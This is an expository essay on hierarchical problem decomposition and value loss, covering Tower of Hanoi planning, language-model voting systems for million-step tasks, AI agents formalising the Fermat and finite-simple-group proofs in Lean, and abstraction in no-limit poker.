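The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which good subgoals follow directly from the rules. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can go to the third peg only when all the others are on the middle peg. The player therefore has to move the smaller disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. Moving the smaller disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the shortest solution for n disks has length M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, this comes to 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. Because this minimum is known, we can measure a plan's value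 loss by counting its moves.

### Searching in pieces

A planner that doesn't know the solution has to search for it. Three moves are legal in almost every position, because the smallest disk can go to either of the other two pegs and one other disk can move. With b choices at each step and a solution of d steps, there are bᵈ sequences to try. The four-disk solution takes 15 moves, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, sequences.

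If the planner can divide the solution into k independent pieces of equal length, it has to try only about k × b^(d/k) sequences. For five pieces of three moves each, that is 5 × 3³ = 135. The planner adds the work for the pieces instead of multiplying it, as with the clicking dials of Simon's safe.

Richard Korf analyzed this saving in 1987, and Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, showed that under certain assumptions a hierarchy reduces search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. In their version of the derivation, in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, Montgomery and Durfee (1993) also count the work of finding the coarse plan. If the solution has 16 steps and the coarse plan has four, the planner solves five problems of four steps each, one for the coarse plan and one for each piece. With b = 3, that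 is 5 × 3⁴ = 405 sequences instead of 43 million. If there are more levels and each plan is twice as long as the one above it, the planner solves 15 problems of two steps each, for 135 sequences. Doubling the length of the solution then roughly doubles the work.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the levels correspond to disk sizes. With three disks, the coarsest plan includes only the largest, disk 3, and moves it to the third peg in one step. The next plan has three steps because disk 2 must move out of the way first and then back on top of disk 3. Adding disk 1 in the same way gives the full seven moves. Montgomery and Durfee timed a program on puzzles of increasing size and found that its planning time grew exponentially without the hierarchy and linearly with it. When they simulated a separate agent for each piece, the elapsed time grew only with the logarithm of the solution length, but the agents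 together used more computation because they had to exchange messages.

These savings are largest in comparison with a very wasteful planner. Four disks have only 3⁴ = 81 possible positions, so a planner that remembers where it has been never needs to examine 14 million sequences. Knoblock (1990), in *Abstracting the tower of hanoi*, found that the benefit depends on how much of the puzzle the planner would otherwise explore. The savings were exponential for breadth-first search, which explores everything, and smaller for depth-first search, which follows one line of moves and backs up when it fails. Even if a hierarchy eliminates almost all search, it can't reduce the number of moves required, which is more than a million for 20 disks.

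### Coarse plans that cannot be filled in

Knoblock's analysis assumes that the pieces are of equal size, that longer problems get more levels, that the final plan is not much longer than the best one, and that the planner never has to revise a coarse plan. The last assumption is the most demanding. Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang called it the downward refinement property. It means that if a problem has a solution, every coarse plan for it can be filled in at the next level without undoing the plan's steps.

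The Tower of Hanoi has this property because a small disk can rest on any larger one. The small disks can always move out of the way without disturbing the large ones, whatever a coarse plan does with the large ones. By contrast, Korf (1985) observed that every known method for the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube has to disturb pieces already in place to place the others. His remedy was the macro-operator, or macro, a stored sequence of moves that the planner treats as one action. A macro for the cube may disturb the pieces already in place, as long as it puts them back by the end.

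A computer can find some useful hierarchies quickly. *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) describes ALPINE, a program that uses a problem's definition to work out which facts can affect which others, then arranges them in levels so that filling in the details never undoes what the coarse plan achieved. For the Tower of Hanoi and three robot and machine-shop domains, building a hierarchy took between 0.3 and 4.5 seconds, and planning with it was faster and produced shorter plans than planning without one. Finding the best abstraction is NP-hard, so ALPINE instead looks for one with a property it can check.

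ALPINE also builds a new hierarchy for each problem, because the same fact can be a detail in one and essential in another. A robot that has to carry boxes between rooms can ignore doors in its coarse plan and open each one when it gets there. If its task is to close a particular door, that door belongs in the coarse plan. But ALPINE cannot guarantee that a coarse plan can be filled in. A coarse plan that ignores keys might send the robot through a locked door whose key is on the other side.

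The planner then has to back up and try another coarse plan. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) notes that planners can rarely rely on the downward refinement property in practice. Bacchus and Yang also analyzed hierarchies in which each coarse plan has only some probability of being filled in. If that probability is 80% at each of ten levels, a coarse plan can be filled in at every level only 11% of the time. Montgomery and Durfee's hierarchy still helped in a robot delivery task that broke many of the assumptions, but it only added overhead when they relaxed the assumptions further.

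A hierarchy can also lead to a very bad plan even without backtracking. In *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* (1995), Bäckström and Jonsson studied Knoblock's method of building hierarchies. They later wrote in *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning* that the method can give an exponential speed-up in some cases and solutions exponentially longer than the best one in others.

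In an invented example, a robot can leave a building through a gate, which is one step in the coarse plan, or along a corridor, which is two. The gate opens only after the robot has moved a 20-disk tower from one peg to another, but the coarse plan leaves out the disks. The planner chooses the gate because it takes fewer steps, and the robot then makes more than a million moves to save one step in the coarse plan. Every step of that plan can be expanded into detailed moves, and nothing has to be undone, but the hierarchy still produces a poor plan because it doesn't count the moves needed to open the gate.

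### The utility problem

A planner has to spend time considering stored shortcuts even when they don't help. Steven Minton called this the utility problem in the 1980s, after finding that programs that learned from experience could spend more time checking what they had stored than they saved by using it.

A planner that chooses among three moves at each of 12 steps has 3¹² = 531,441 possible sequences. If it also stores four macros of two moves each and can build the whole solution from macros, it has seven choices at each of six steps, or 7⁶ = 117,649 sequences. With ten such macros the number is 13⁶, or about 4.8 million, nine times as many as without macros. If there are b basic moves, adding m macros of length L reduces this count only if b + m is smaller than bᴸ. Longer macros meet this condition more easily, but they fit fewer problems.

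A program can limit the damage by storing macros selectively. *A Heuristic Approach to the Discovery of Macro-operators* (Iba, 1989) describes a program that proposes macros while working on a problem, screens them before storing them, and later drops those that have not proved useful. The screening also takes computation, so a program that is rarely given similar problems may be better off storing no macros.

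### Language models and the missing moves

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used the puzzle to test language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They asked reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, for the full list of moves. Their paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that performance began to collapse at seven or eight disks. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with about ten disks it came within the first 100 or so of roughly 1,000. Including the solution strategy in the prompt made little difference.

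One objection was that the models had reached their limits on text length. The Apple researchers answered that the failures occurred well within those limits. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked some leading models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. The comment argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi requires only a trivial decision.

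The comment's tests were preliminary, but they suggest that the models had learned the hierarchy and could not reliably carry it out move by move. They are weaker evidence that a model could find subgoals in an unfamiliar puzzle, since the Hanoi program is a textbook exercise. Some exponentially long plans can be described compactly, often with macros that call themselves, but Bäckström and Jonsson prove that not all of them can.

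Another criticism is that some of the Apple team's River Crossing puzzles had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out. This does not apply to the Tower of Hanoi, which is always solvable. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles and newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. It describes the same sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi once the solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of the position.

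Such a collapse can occur even if the error rate per move stays constant. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes s moves with probability pˢ. At an error rate of 1%, it succeeds 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten.

### A million moves without an error

At that rate, the model has virtually no chance of solving the puzzle with twenty disks. Even with one error per 10,000 moves, its chance would be 0.9999^1,048,575, which is less than one in 10⁴⁵. To have an even chance, it would have to average no more than one error per 1.5 million moves.

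Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle in the minimum number of moves, so the value loss was zero. Their system, MAKER, calls a language model separately for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next step.

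The mathematics of this vote is simple if we assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers agree with one another. For every series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror-image series that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The mirror image is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ, so the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With one error in 10,000 and a required lead of two votes, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million steps. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves changes as follows:

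| Errors per answer | Single answer | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | e⁻¹⁰⁵³⁹ | e⁻¹⁰⁷ | 34% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | e⁻¹⁰⁴⁹ | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | e⁻¹⁰⁵ | 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The necessary lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so the total computation grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

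Voting works this well only if the pieces are small. Two answers of m moves count as the same vote only if every move matches, and the chance that an answer is entirely correct falls as pᵐ, where p is the chance of getting one move right. At an error rate of 1%, asking for 1,000 moves at a time instead of one multiplies the expected cost by about 23,000 for the same lead in votes. Simon's watchmaker Tempus had the same problem, because he lost all his work on an unfinished watch whenever he was interrupted.

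Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because it had the lowest expected cost of the commercial models they compared. Its error rate did not rise noticeably with the number of disks. They accepted an answer once it led by three votes, which took 18 rounds of voting for one step. They discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Discarding these answers mattered mainly because errors were not fully independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would predict.

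Humans supplied most of the decomposition. They made each move one step, decided that an agent needed only the disk positions and the previous move, and chose the output format and the rules for discarding answers. They also put the strategy in the prompt, although it was the one language models most often suggest when asked. In this strategy, for an even number of disks, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along on every other turn, going from the third peg back to the first. On the turns in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

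A player who follows this rule needs neither search nor subgoals, so the run did not use the hierarchy of disk sizes. It used a different abstraction, which replaces the history of the game with the current position and the last move. This loses nothing, because no earlier move affects which move is best now. The researchers could also estimate the error rate in advance by comparing sample answers with the known solution, which would be harder in a task without one.

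Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, which they used to study reliable execution. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into such small steps, or would take too much computation to divide. In a preliminary experiment, they had agents propose ways to split the multiplication of large numbers into steps and vote on the proposals, and they call the results promising.

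### Hard steps and lossy handoffs

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) attributes the run's success to small steps and cross-checking, which in its theory can keep errors close to zero even in very long tasks. But repeated answers from one model are a useful check only if the model is usually right. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, more votes make the result worse. A lead of three votes selects the right answer in 23% of cases, and a lead of ten does so in fewer than 2%.

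Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of n pieces must swap places along a line by sliding and jumping. The puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 195 for n = 13. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step. In Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. With one call per move and voting, it solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13.

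Their remedy gives the model a little more context. If several separate answers agree, the system accepts them. Otherwise, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. The system discards predictions that contradict moves already made, then chooses the current move by a vote among the rest. Predicting further ahead can reveal that a move leads nowhere. With this method, o4-mini succeeded in 76% of attempts at n = 13.

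Which steps were hard depended on the model and the size of the puzzle. With ordinary voting, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 96% of attempts at n = 16 but none at n = 15. With lookahead, it succeeded in every attempt at both sizes. Different models mostly failed on different steps, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining models. Splitting the task into the smallest possible pieces was not always best. On larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make any number of moves before restarting than when it made one move per call.

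Inspecting the result of each step can also catch repeated errors. *V-CAGE* (Liu, Wang and Ye, 2026) did this when generating training data for simulated robots. A program can run without an error message and still leave a switch unturned, so a second model looked at an image after each subtask and rejected the attempt if the subtask had failed. Robots trained on the resulting data succeeded in 65% of trials across 35 tasks, compared with 47% for robots trained on unchecked data. V-CAGE also placed objects more carefully, so checking may account for only part of the gain.

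Even perfect voting cannot restore information that one step fails to pass to the next. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that if each handoff has a loss of h, the chance of completing L steps is at most e^(−(L−1)h). A million-step task therefore needs a loss of around one in a million or less. In the Tower of Hanoi the loss is close to zero, because a list of disk positions describes the situation completely. If agents passed on summaries instead, with a loss of one in 10,000 per handoff, the chance of success over the same number of steps would again be at most about e⁻¹⁰⁵.

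## Computer-checked proofs: large problems split into lemmas

Mathematicians divide long proofs into smaller theorems called lemmas. A lemma is an unusually reliable subgoal because its statement fixes exactly what the rest of the proof may assume. With a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, people or AI agents can prove thousands of lemmas separately and be sure that they fit together. In 2026, AI agents used this method to produce computer-checked versions of two famously difficult proofs.

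### What a lemma hides

Both projects checked their proofs with Lean, a programming language in which a mathematical statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that the function has the right type. This check requires no insight into the mathematics, just as a compiler can check that a function returns a number without knowing what the number is for.

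A function of this kind works with every proof of A, so people can use a lemma in the same way whether its proof is one line or 7,000 lines long. Using the lemma in effect groups all its possible proofs into a single state, and the differences between them do not affect the truth of the final theorem.

A lemma's statement can still leave out something that a user needs. An example is the lemma that for every whole number n, there is a prime number larger than n. The usual proof also shows that one of these primes is at most n! + 1, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. A mathematician who needs this upper limit can't get it from the lemma as stated, so someone has to state and prove a stronger one.

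Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, describe a platform that stores statements separately from proofs. An agent can prove a theorem from lemmas that nobody has proved yet, which they call a proof-sketch. Their example is the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. An n-dimensional cube has 2ⁿ corners. If we pick one more than half of them, at least one of the picked corners has √n or more picked neighbors. The proof uses three lemmas about square tables of numbers and their eigenvalues, which measure how much a table stretches space in particular directions:

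- A table of 0s, 1s and −1s can record which corners of the cube are neighbors in such a way that half of its 2ⁿ eigenvalues are √n and half are −√n.
- If we keep only m rows of a symmetric table with N rows, and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller table is at least the (N − m + 1)th largest eigenvalue of the full one.
- The largest eigenvalue of a table that records neighbors in this way is never greater than the largest number of neighbors that any corner has.

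Here N = 2ⁿ and m = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, so N − m + 1 = 2ⁿ⁻¹. The 2ⁿ⁻¹th largest eigenvalue of the full table is √n, so the smaller table has an eigenvalue of at least √n. Some picked corner therefore has at least √n picked neighbors. On an ordinary cube, for example, any five of the eight corners include one with at least two neighbors among the other four.

Lean can accept this argument before the three lemmas are proved, because it doesn't use their proofs. Three agents can then work on the lemmas without seeing the argument or one another's work. Once Lean has accepted a proof-sketch, proving all its lemmas is enough to prove the theorem, whereas achieving every subgoal did not guarantee a good budget for Milwaukee's playgrounds. Prove2Me also forbids changes to published statements, so nobody can alter a lemma that others rely on.

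A proof sketch may still be impossible to fill in. In the Sensitivity project, one agent's sketch relied on a lemma that a second agent proved false. The first agent added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London began work on a Lean proof in 2024, with funding until 2029. In August 2026, dozens of agents running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, finished a Lean proof in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run.

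Mathematicians had supplied the top levels of the decomposition. The agents followed a version of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. Suppose that the equation has a solution. One can use it to construct a curve called the Frey curve. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that an algebraic object attached to this curve cannot be broken into smaller ones. Wiles's argument shows that the curve corresponds to a modular form, which is a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that a particularly simple kind of modular form must exist. No such form exists, so the equation has no solution.

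Below this level, the agents wrote the statements themselves. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, where a shared graph showed which statements were still open and what depended on them. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. The platform marked a theorem as proved once agents had proved every lemma under it, so nobody had to merge the results by hand. On the eleventh evening, an agent proved the last open statement, and the rest of the proof was complete within seconds. The finished tree contains 29,511 theorems, and the agents had proved about 800 others that it doesn't use.

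The agents revised the plan throughout the run, and their estimates were often wrong. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but the agents finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent took just over two hours to complete a step that the plan had estimated would take weeks, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. Another estimate was far too low. One agent had expected a lemma to take a few days, but another noticed that its proof needed Ribet's theorem, which the project estimated would take months. The lemma covered a whole class of curves, but the argument needed only the Frey curve, for which there was a shortcut. A lemma can therefore be too strong as well as too weak, since proving more than the argument needs may take far more work.

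People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other mathematics. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University built Prove2Me, occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. Anthropic's team rechecked the whole proof because the platform had tested each proof only against the statements of the lemmas it used. If the proof of lemma A relied on B and the proof of B relied on A, both would pass, though neither lemma had been proved. The team recompiled every proof outside the platform and then built the whole tree as a single project, which would have failed if any proof had been missing.

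### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and reverse, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, which do not break down further. The classification lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen infinite families called groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The company produced a Lean version in 24 days.

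Here too, mathematicians had found the main subgoals decades earlier. As Testa (2026) explains, they suppose that some simple groups are missing from the list and consider the smallest of them. All its smaller subgroups are then built from simple groups already on the list. A theorem that Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963 implies that the missing group contains an involution, a transformation that cancels itself when applied twice. The transformations that give the same result whether they are applied before or after the involution form a smaller subgroup. Because the building blocks of this subgroup are known, mathematicians can study it to try to identify the whole group.

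Axiom's staff did much more of the planning than Anthropic's. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and shows the blueprint they gave the agents at the start, with 108 milestones from 139 papers and books. A Chinese press account, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), reports that people also divided the work into about 380 smaller tasks. Lead agents split up the difficult arguments, while others searched for existing results or wrote Lean code. An agent that needed a result nobody had proved yet passed the job to another agent. All the results went into a shared code base, which grew to 43.1 million lines. The agents wrote so quickly that rechecking the code became a bottleneck, and Axiom's engineers had to build a new caching system during the run.

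An error in the published mathematics caused the most serious revision of the plan. The project found 34 noteworthy places where the published arguments needed repair, not counting many misprints and other minor slips. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is used to deduce facts about a whole group from its subgroups. Axiom had chosen to follow John Walter's 1986 proof, one step of which assumes that a certain operation never leads outside a given family of groups. The agents found a counterexample, the group PSL₂(49), for which the operation produces a group outside that family.

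Switching to a later proof would have required formalizing many new results. Axiom instead consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had both worked on the original classification. According to 虎嗅网, the mathematicians worked out a new route based on Solomon's ideas from 1976, and Axiom's agents then proved the new theorem it required. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true all along, although its proof was wrong. A plan could therefore rely on the theorem's statement but not on the steps of Walter's proof.

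### Errors that a checker cannot catch

Lean can verify that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog. A two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

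Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous, because the statement can still be proved. If the definition of a sporadic group were so loose that every group met it, the classification would be trivial to prove. The real statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. In November 2026, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. In his view, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A definition that left out a real simple group would make the classification false and therefore impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that lets in too many groups, since the theorem might still be provable but would be a weaker result.

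The Fermat proof is less exposed to this danger because its goal is a single line about whole numbers. The agents proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases the argument needed, so their versions do not establish the general theorems. This does not weaken the final result, because Lean has checked every step from the axioms to the goal. A mistake in an intermediate statement can still waste work. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma after reasoning about a case without computing it. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof.

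Lean code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the proved statements captured the intended meaning. On Prove2Me, people therefore check a small core, consisting of the goal, its definitions and the main milestones. To help them, an agent that sees only the Lean code translates it back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the result with the original.

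The checker itself can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. Anthropic's team had also run its proof through nanoda, a separately written version of Lean's kernel, which accepted every part. A single bug is much less likely to make two independent programs accept a false proof.

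### A complete proof can be far from the shortest

A proof is either complete or not, so if the aim is a correct proof of the stated theorem, both projects reached the maximum and the value loss is zero. The loss is unknown, and could be very large, if the aim is the shortest proof or the cheapest to produce. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines of Lean. Claude later assessed the result at Anthropic's request and estimated that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere in the source tree. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Removing the copies would shorten the proof considerably and require no new ideas.

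This duplication comes from the same separation that let the agents work in parallel. An agent could use any published statement without reading its proof, but it could not use the roughly 533,000 minor lemmas inside those proofs, so it often had to write its own version of something another agent had already proved. Like the robot that took the nearest door out of each room, the agents could do each part adequately and still waste effort overall.

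Completing a proof is also weak evidence that its cost was near the minimum. Chen and colleagues compare two textbook projects of similar size. The earlier one used 30,000 agents to produce 130,000 lines at an estimated cost of $100,000. On Prove2Me, six agents produced 151,000 lines in 13 days with $400 worth of subscriptions. The books, models and pricing all differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the saving came from better organization. But the first project was just as complete as the second, so completion alone couldn't show whether there was a much cheaper way to do it.

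The best decomposition also depends on how people want to use the result. Claude judged the Fermat proof unsuitable for Lean's main mathematical library, partly because many of its lemmas cover only special cases. In contrast, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a project that turned a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry into a library of definitions and theorems for later proofs to import. General lemmas may take longer to prove, but like the doorway options in the gridworld, they can save more time overall when many later tasks reuse them.

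### Known proofs and new ones

Both projects began with an outline that had taken mathematicians decades to find. The agents supplied many smaller ideas. On the fifth day of the Fermat run, for instance, an agent stuck on a geometric problem found an algebraic way around it. But the run did not test whether agents could have thought of the Frey curve. Anthropic contrasts the project with the AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

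Much of the difficulty of proving a new theorem lies in choosing the lemmas, and a checker gives only limited help with that. Like the click of a dial in Simon's safe, its acceptance of a proof confirms that one part is correct, but it accepts proofs of lemmas that contribute nothing to the goal as well as proofs of crucial ones. And until someone proves or disproves a lemma, an agent cannot tell whether it is false or merely hard to prove.

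In 2026, an AI system called Rethlas found a counterexample to the Anderson conjecture, which claims that any ring (a system of objects that can be added and multiplied) with one property also has a stronger one. According to AcademicJobs, a secondary source, Rethlas divided the problem into subgoals, tried small examples and searched a database of 13.6 million mathematical statements. The search turned up a corollary, published in 2006 by a mathematician named Jensen, that provided the key step. Rethlas used it to construct a ring with the weaker property but not the stronger one, and a second system, Archon, translated the argument into Lean.

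## Poker: optimal play in a simplified game, measured in the real one

Unlike the gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi, poker has an opponent who can look for whatever an abstraction leaves out and bet to exploit it. For almost twenty years, the leading poker programs solved a much smaller version of the game and used that solution in the real one. These programs played almost equally well against one another, but an opponent that exploited their weaknesses could beat them by very large margins.

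### A game too large to solve

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players compete for a pot of chips. Before each hand, one player must bet a small blind and the other a big blind, which is twice as large. Each player receives two private cards and bets on them. Three shared cards then appear on the table, followed by a fourth and a fifth, with a round of betting each time. A player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the other player's bet) or raise. If neither player folds, the one with the better five-card combination wins. "No-limit" means a player can bet any number of chips up to a full stack, which is 200 big blinds in the version most researchers use.

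The limit version of the game fixes the size of every bet and has about 10¹⁴ decision points. A program called Cepheus essentially solved it in 2015, using over 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. The no-limit game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. If the work grew in proportion, solving it would take 10¹⁴⁶ times as long, so faster hardware alone would not make it feasible.

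To solve such a game means to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each move a third of the time. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result, v*, whatever the opponent does. The exploitability of a strategy σ is how far its worst result falls short of this guarantee:

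exploitability(σ) = v* − min over τ of u(σ, τ)

Here u(σ, τ) is what σ wins on average against the opposing strategy τ. In rock-paper-scissors, v* is zero. If someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25 per game. Exploitability is a kind of value loss, measured against an opponent who knows the strategy and makes the most harmful reply.

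Match results can completely hide how exploitable a strategy is. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfect player only ties, on average, with someone who always plays rock, even though always playing rock is as exploitable as a strategy can be.

### Building the small game

Sandholm (2015), in *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games*, describes the standard method. Researchers build a smaller game that resembles the real one, compute an approximate equilibrium for it, and translate the resulting strategy back into the real game.

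Poker programs make the game smaller partly by grouping cards. Some groupings lose nothing, because before any shared cards appear, for example, the ace and king of hearts are worth exactly as much as the ace and king of spades. Lossless grouping was enough to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a simpler game with 3.1 billion positions. It leaves Texas hold'em far too large, so programs also group cards that are similar but not equivalent.

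One measure of similarity is the chance of beating an opponent's random cards at the end of the hand. Another is the average of the square of that chance, which gives more weight to cards that might become very strong. Suppose one pair of private cards will have a 50% chance of winning whatever shared cards are still to come, while another is equally likely to become certain to win or certain to lose. Both win half the time, but the average square is 0.25 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. In *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014) sort the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards by their average square and divide them into five groups of about equal size. They divide each group again whenever new shared cards appear.

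The small game also allows only a few bet sizes, often just the size of the pot and all the player's chips. Together, these simplifications reduce 10¹⁶⁰ situations to around 10¹⁴. Most programs find an equilibrium with counterfactual regret minimization, in which the computer plays against itself many times. At each decision, it keeps a running total for each action, called regret, of how much better that action would have done than its current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. The average of its strategies over time approaches an equilibrium of the small game.

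In a real hand, the opponent may make a bet that the small game doesn't include. The program must then treat it as one that it does. If the nearest permitted bets are A and B, Sandholm's formula treats a bet of x as A with probability

(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)),

and otherwise as B, with all bets measured as multiples of the pot. A bet of three quarters of the pot, between permitted bets of a half and one, counts as the smaller one 43% of the time. For a bet of 50.5 pots, halfway between one pot and 100, the figure is only 2%, because such a bet has much more in common with the larger one.

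No such rule can remove the error. Suppose the pot is 100 chips, the opponent bets 75, and the program treats the bet as 100. If the program calls, the pot contains 250 chips, but the program continues with its strategy for a pot of 300. Sandholm calls translation a significant weakness and notes that clever bet sizing by an opponent could make even the best programs highly exploitable.

### A test that looks for leaks

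Nobody can compute the exact exploitability of a strategy in a game as large as no-limit hold'em, but Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to put a lower bound on it. They test a program against an opponent called local best response, which has access to the program's strategy but not its private cards. The opponent starts by treating all the cards the program could hold as equally likely, then updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each of the program's actions. If the program would make a particular bet four times as often with strong cards as with weak ones, that bet quadruples the odds that it holds strong cards rather than weak ones.

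Local best response then compares its possible actions by assuming that, unless the program folds immediately, neither player will bet again. Suppose that the pot is 10 big blinds and it considers betting another 10. If the program would fold 40% of the time, and local best response would win 35% of the remaining hands, the bet is worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.35 × 20 − 0.65 × 10) = 4.3 big blinds.

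It takes the action with the highest value and repeats the calculation at its next turn. Because it plays by the rules, it can't win more on average than the worst-case opponent would, so its average winnings are a lower bound on a strategy's exploitability.

We can test how well local best response measures exploitability by using it against a strategy that always calls. The best reply to that strategy is to wait until all the shared cards are dealt, then bet all 200 big blinds with the better half of one's possible cards. Those cards win three quarters of the time, so the exploitability is ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet from the start, because it bet everything too early. It won 49 when it could only check or call in the first two rounds.

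Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016. The 2016 winner's developers could not take part before the paper's deadline. They also tested a program that distinguished every card but used only pot-sized and all-in bets, with stacks of 100 big blinds. The table shows how much local best response won against each program, in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). A negative number means the program beat local best response.

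| Program | Fold and call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets added | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
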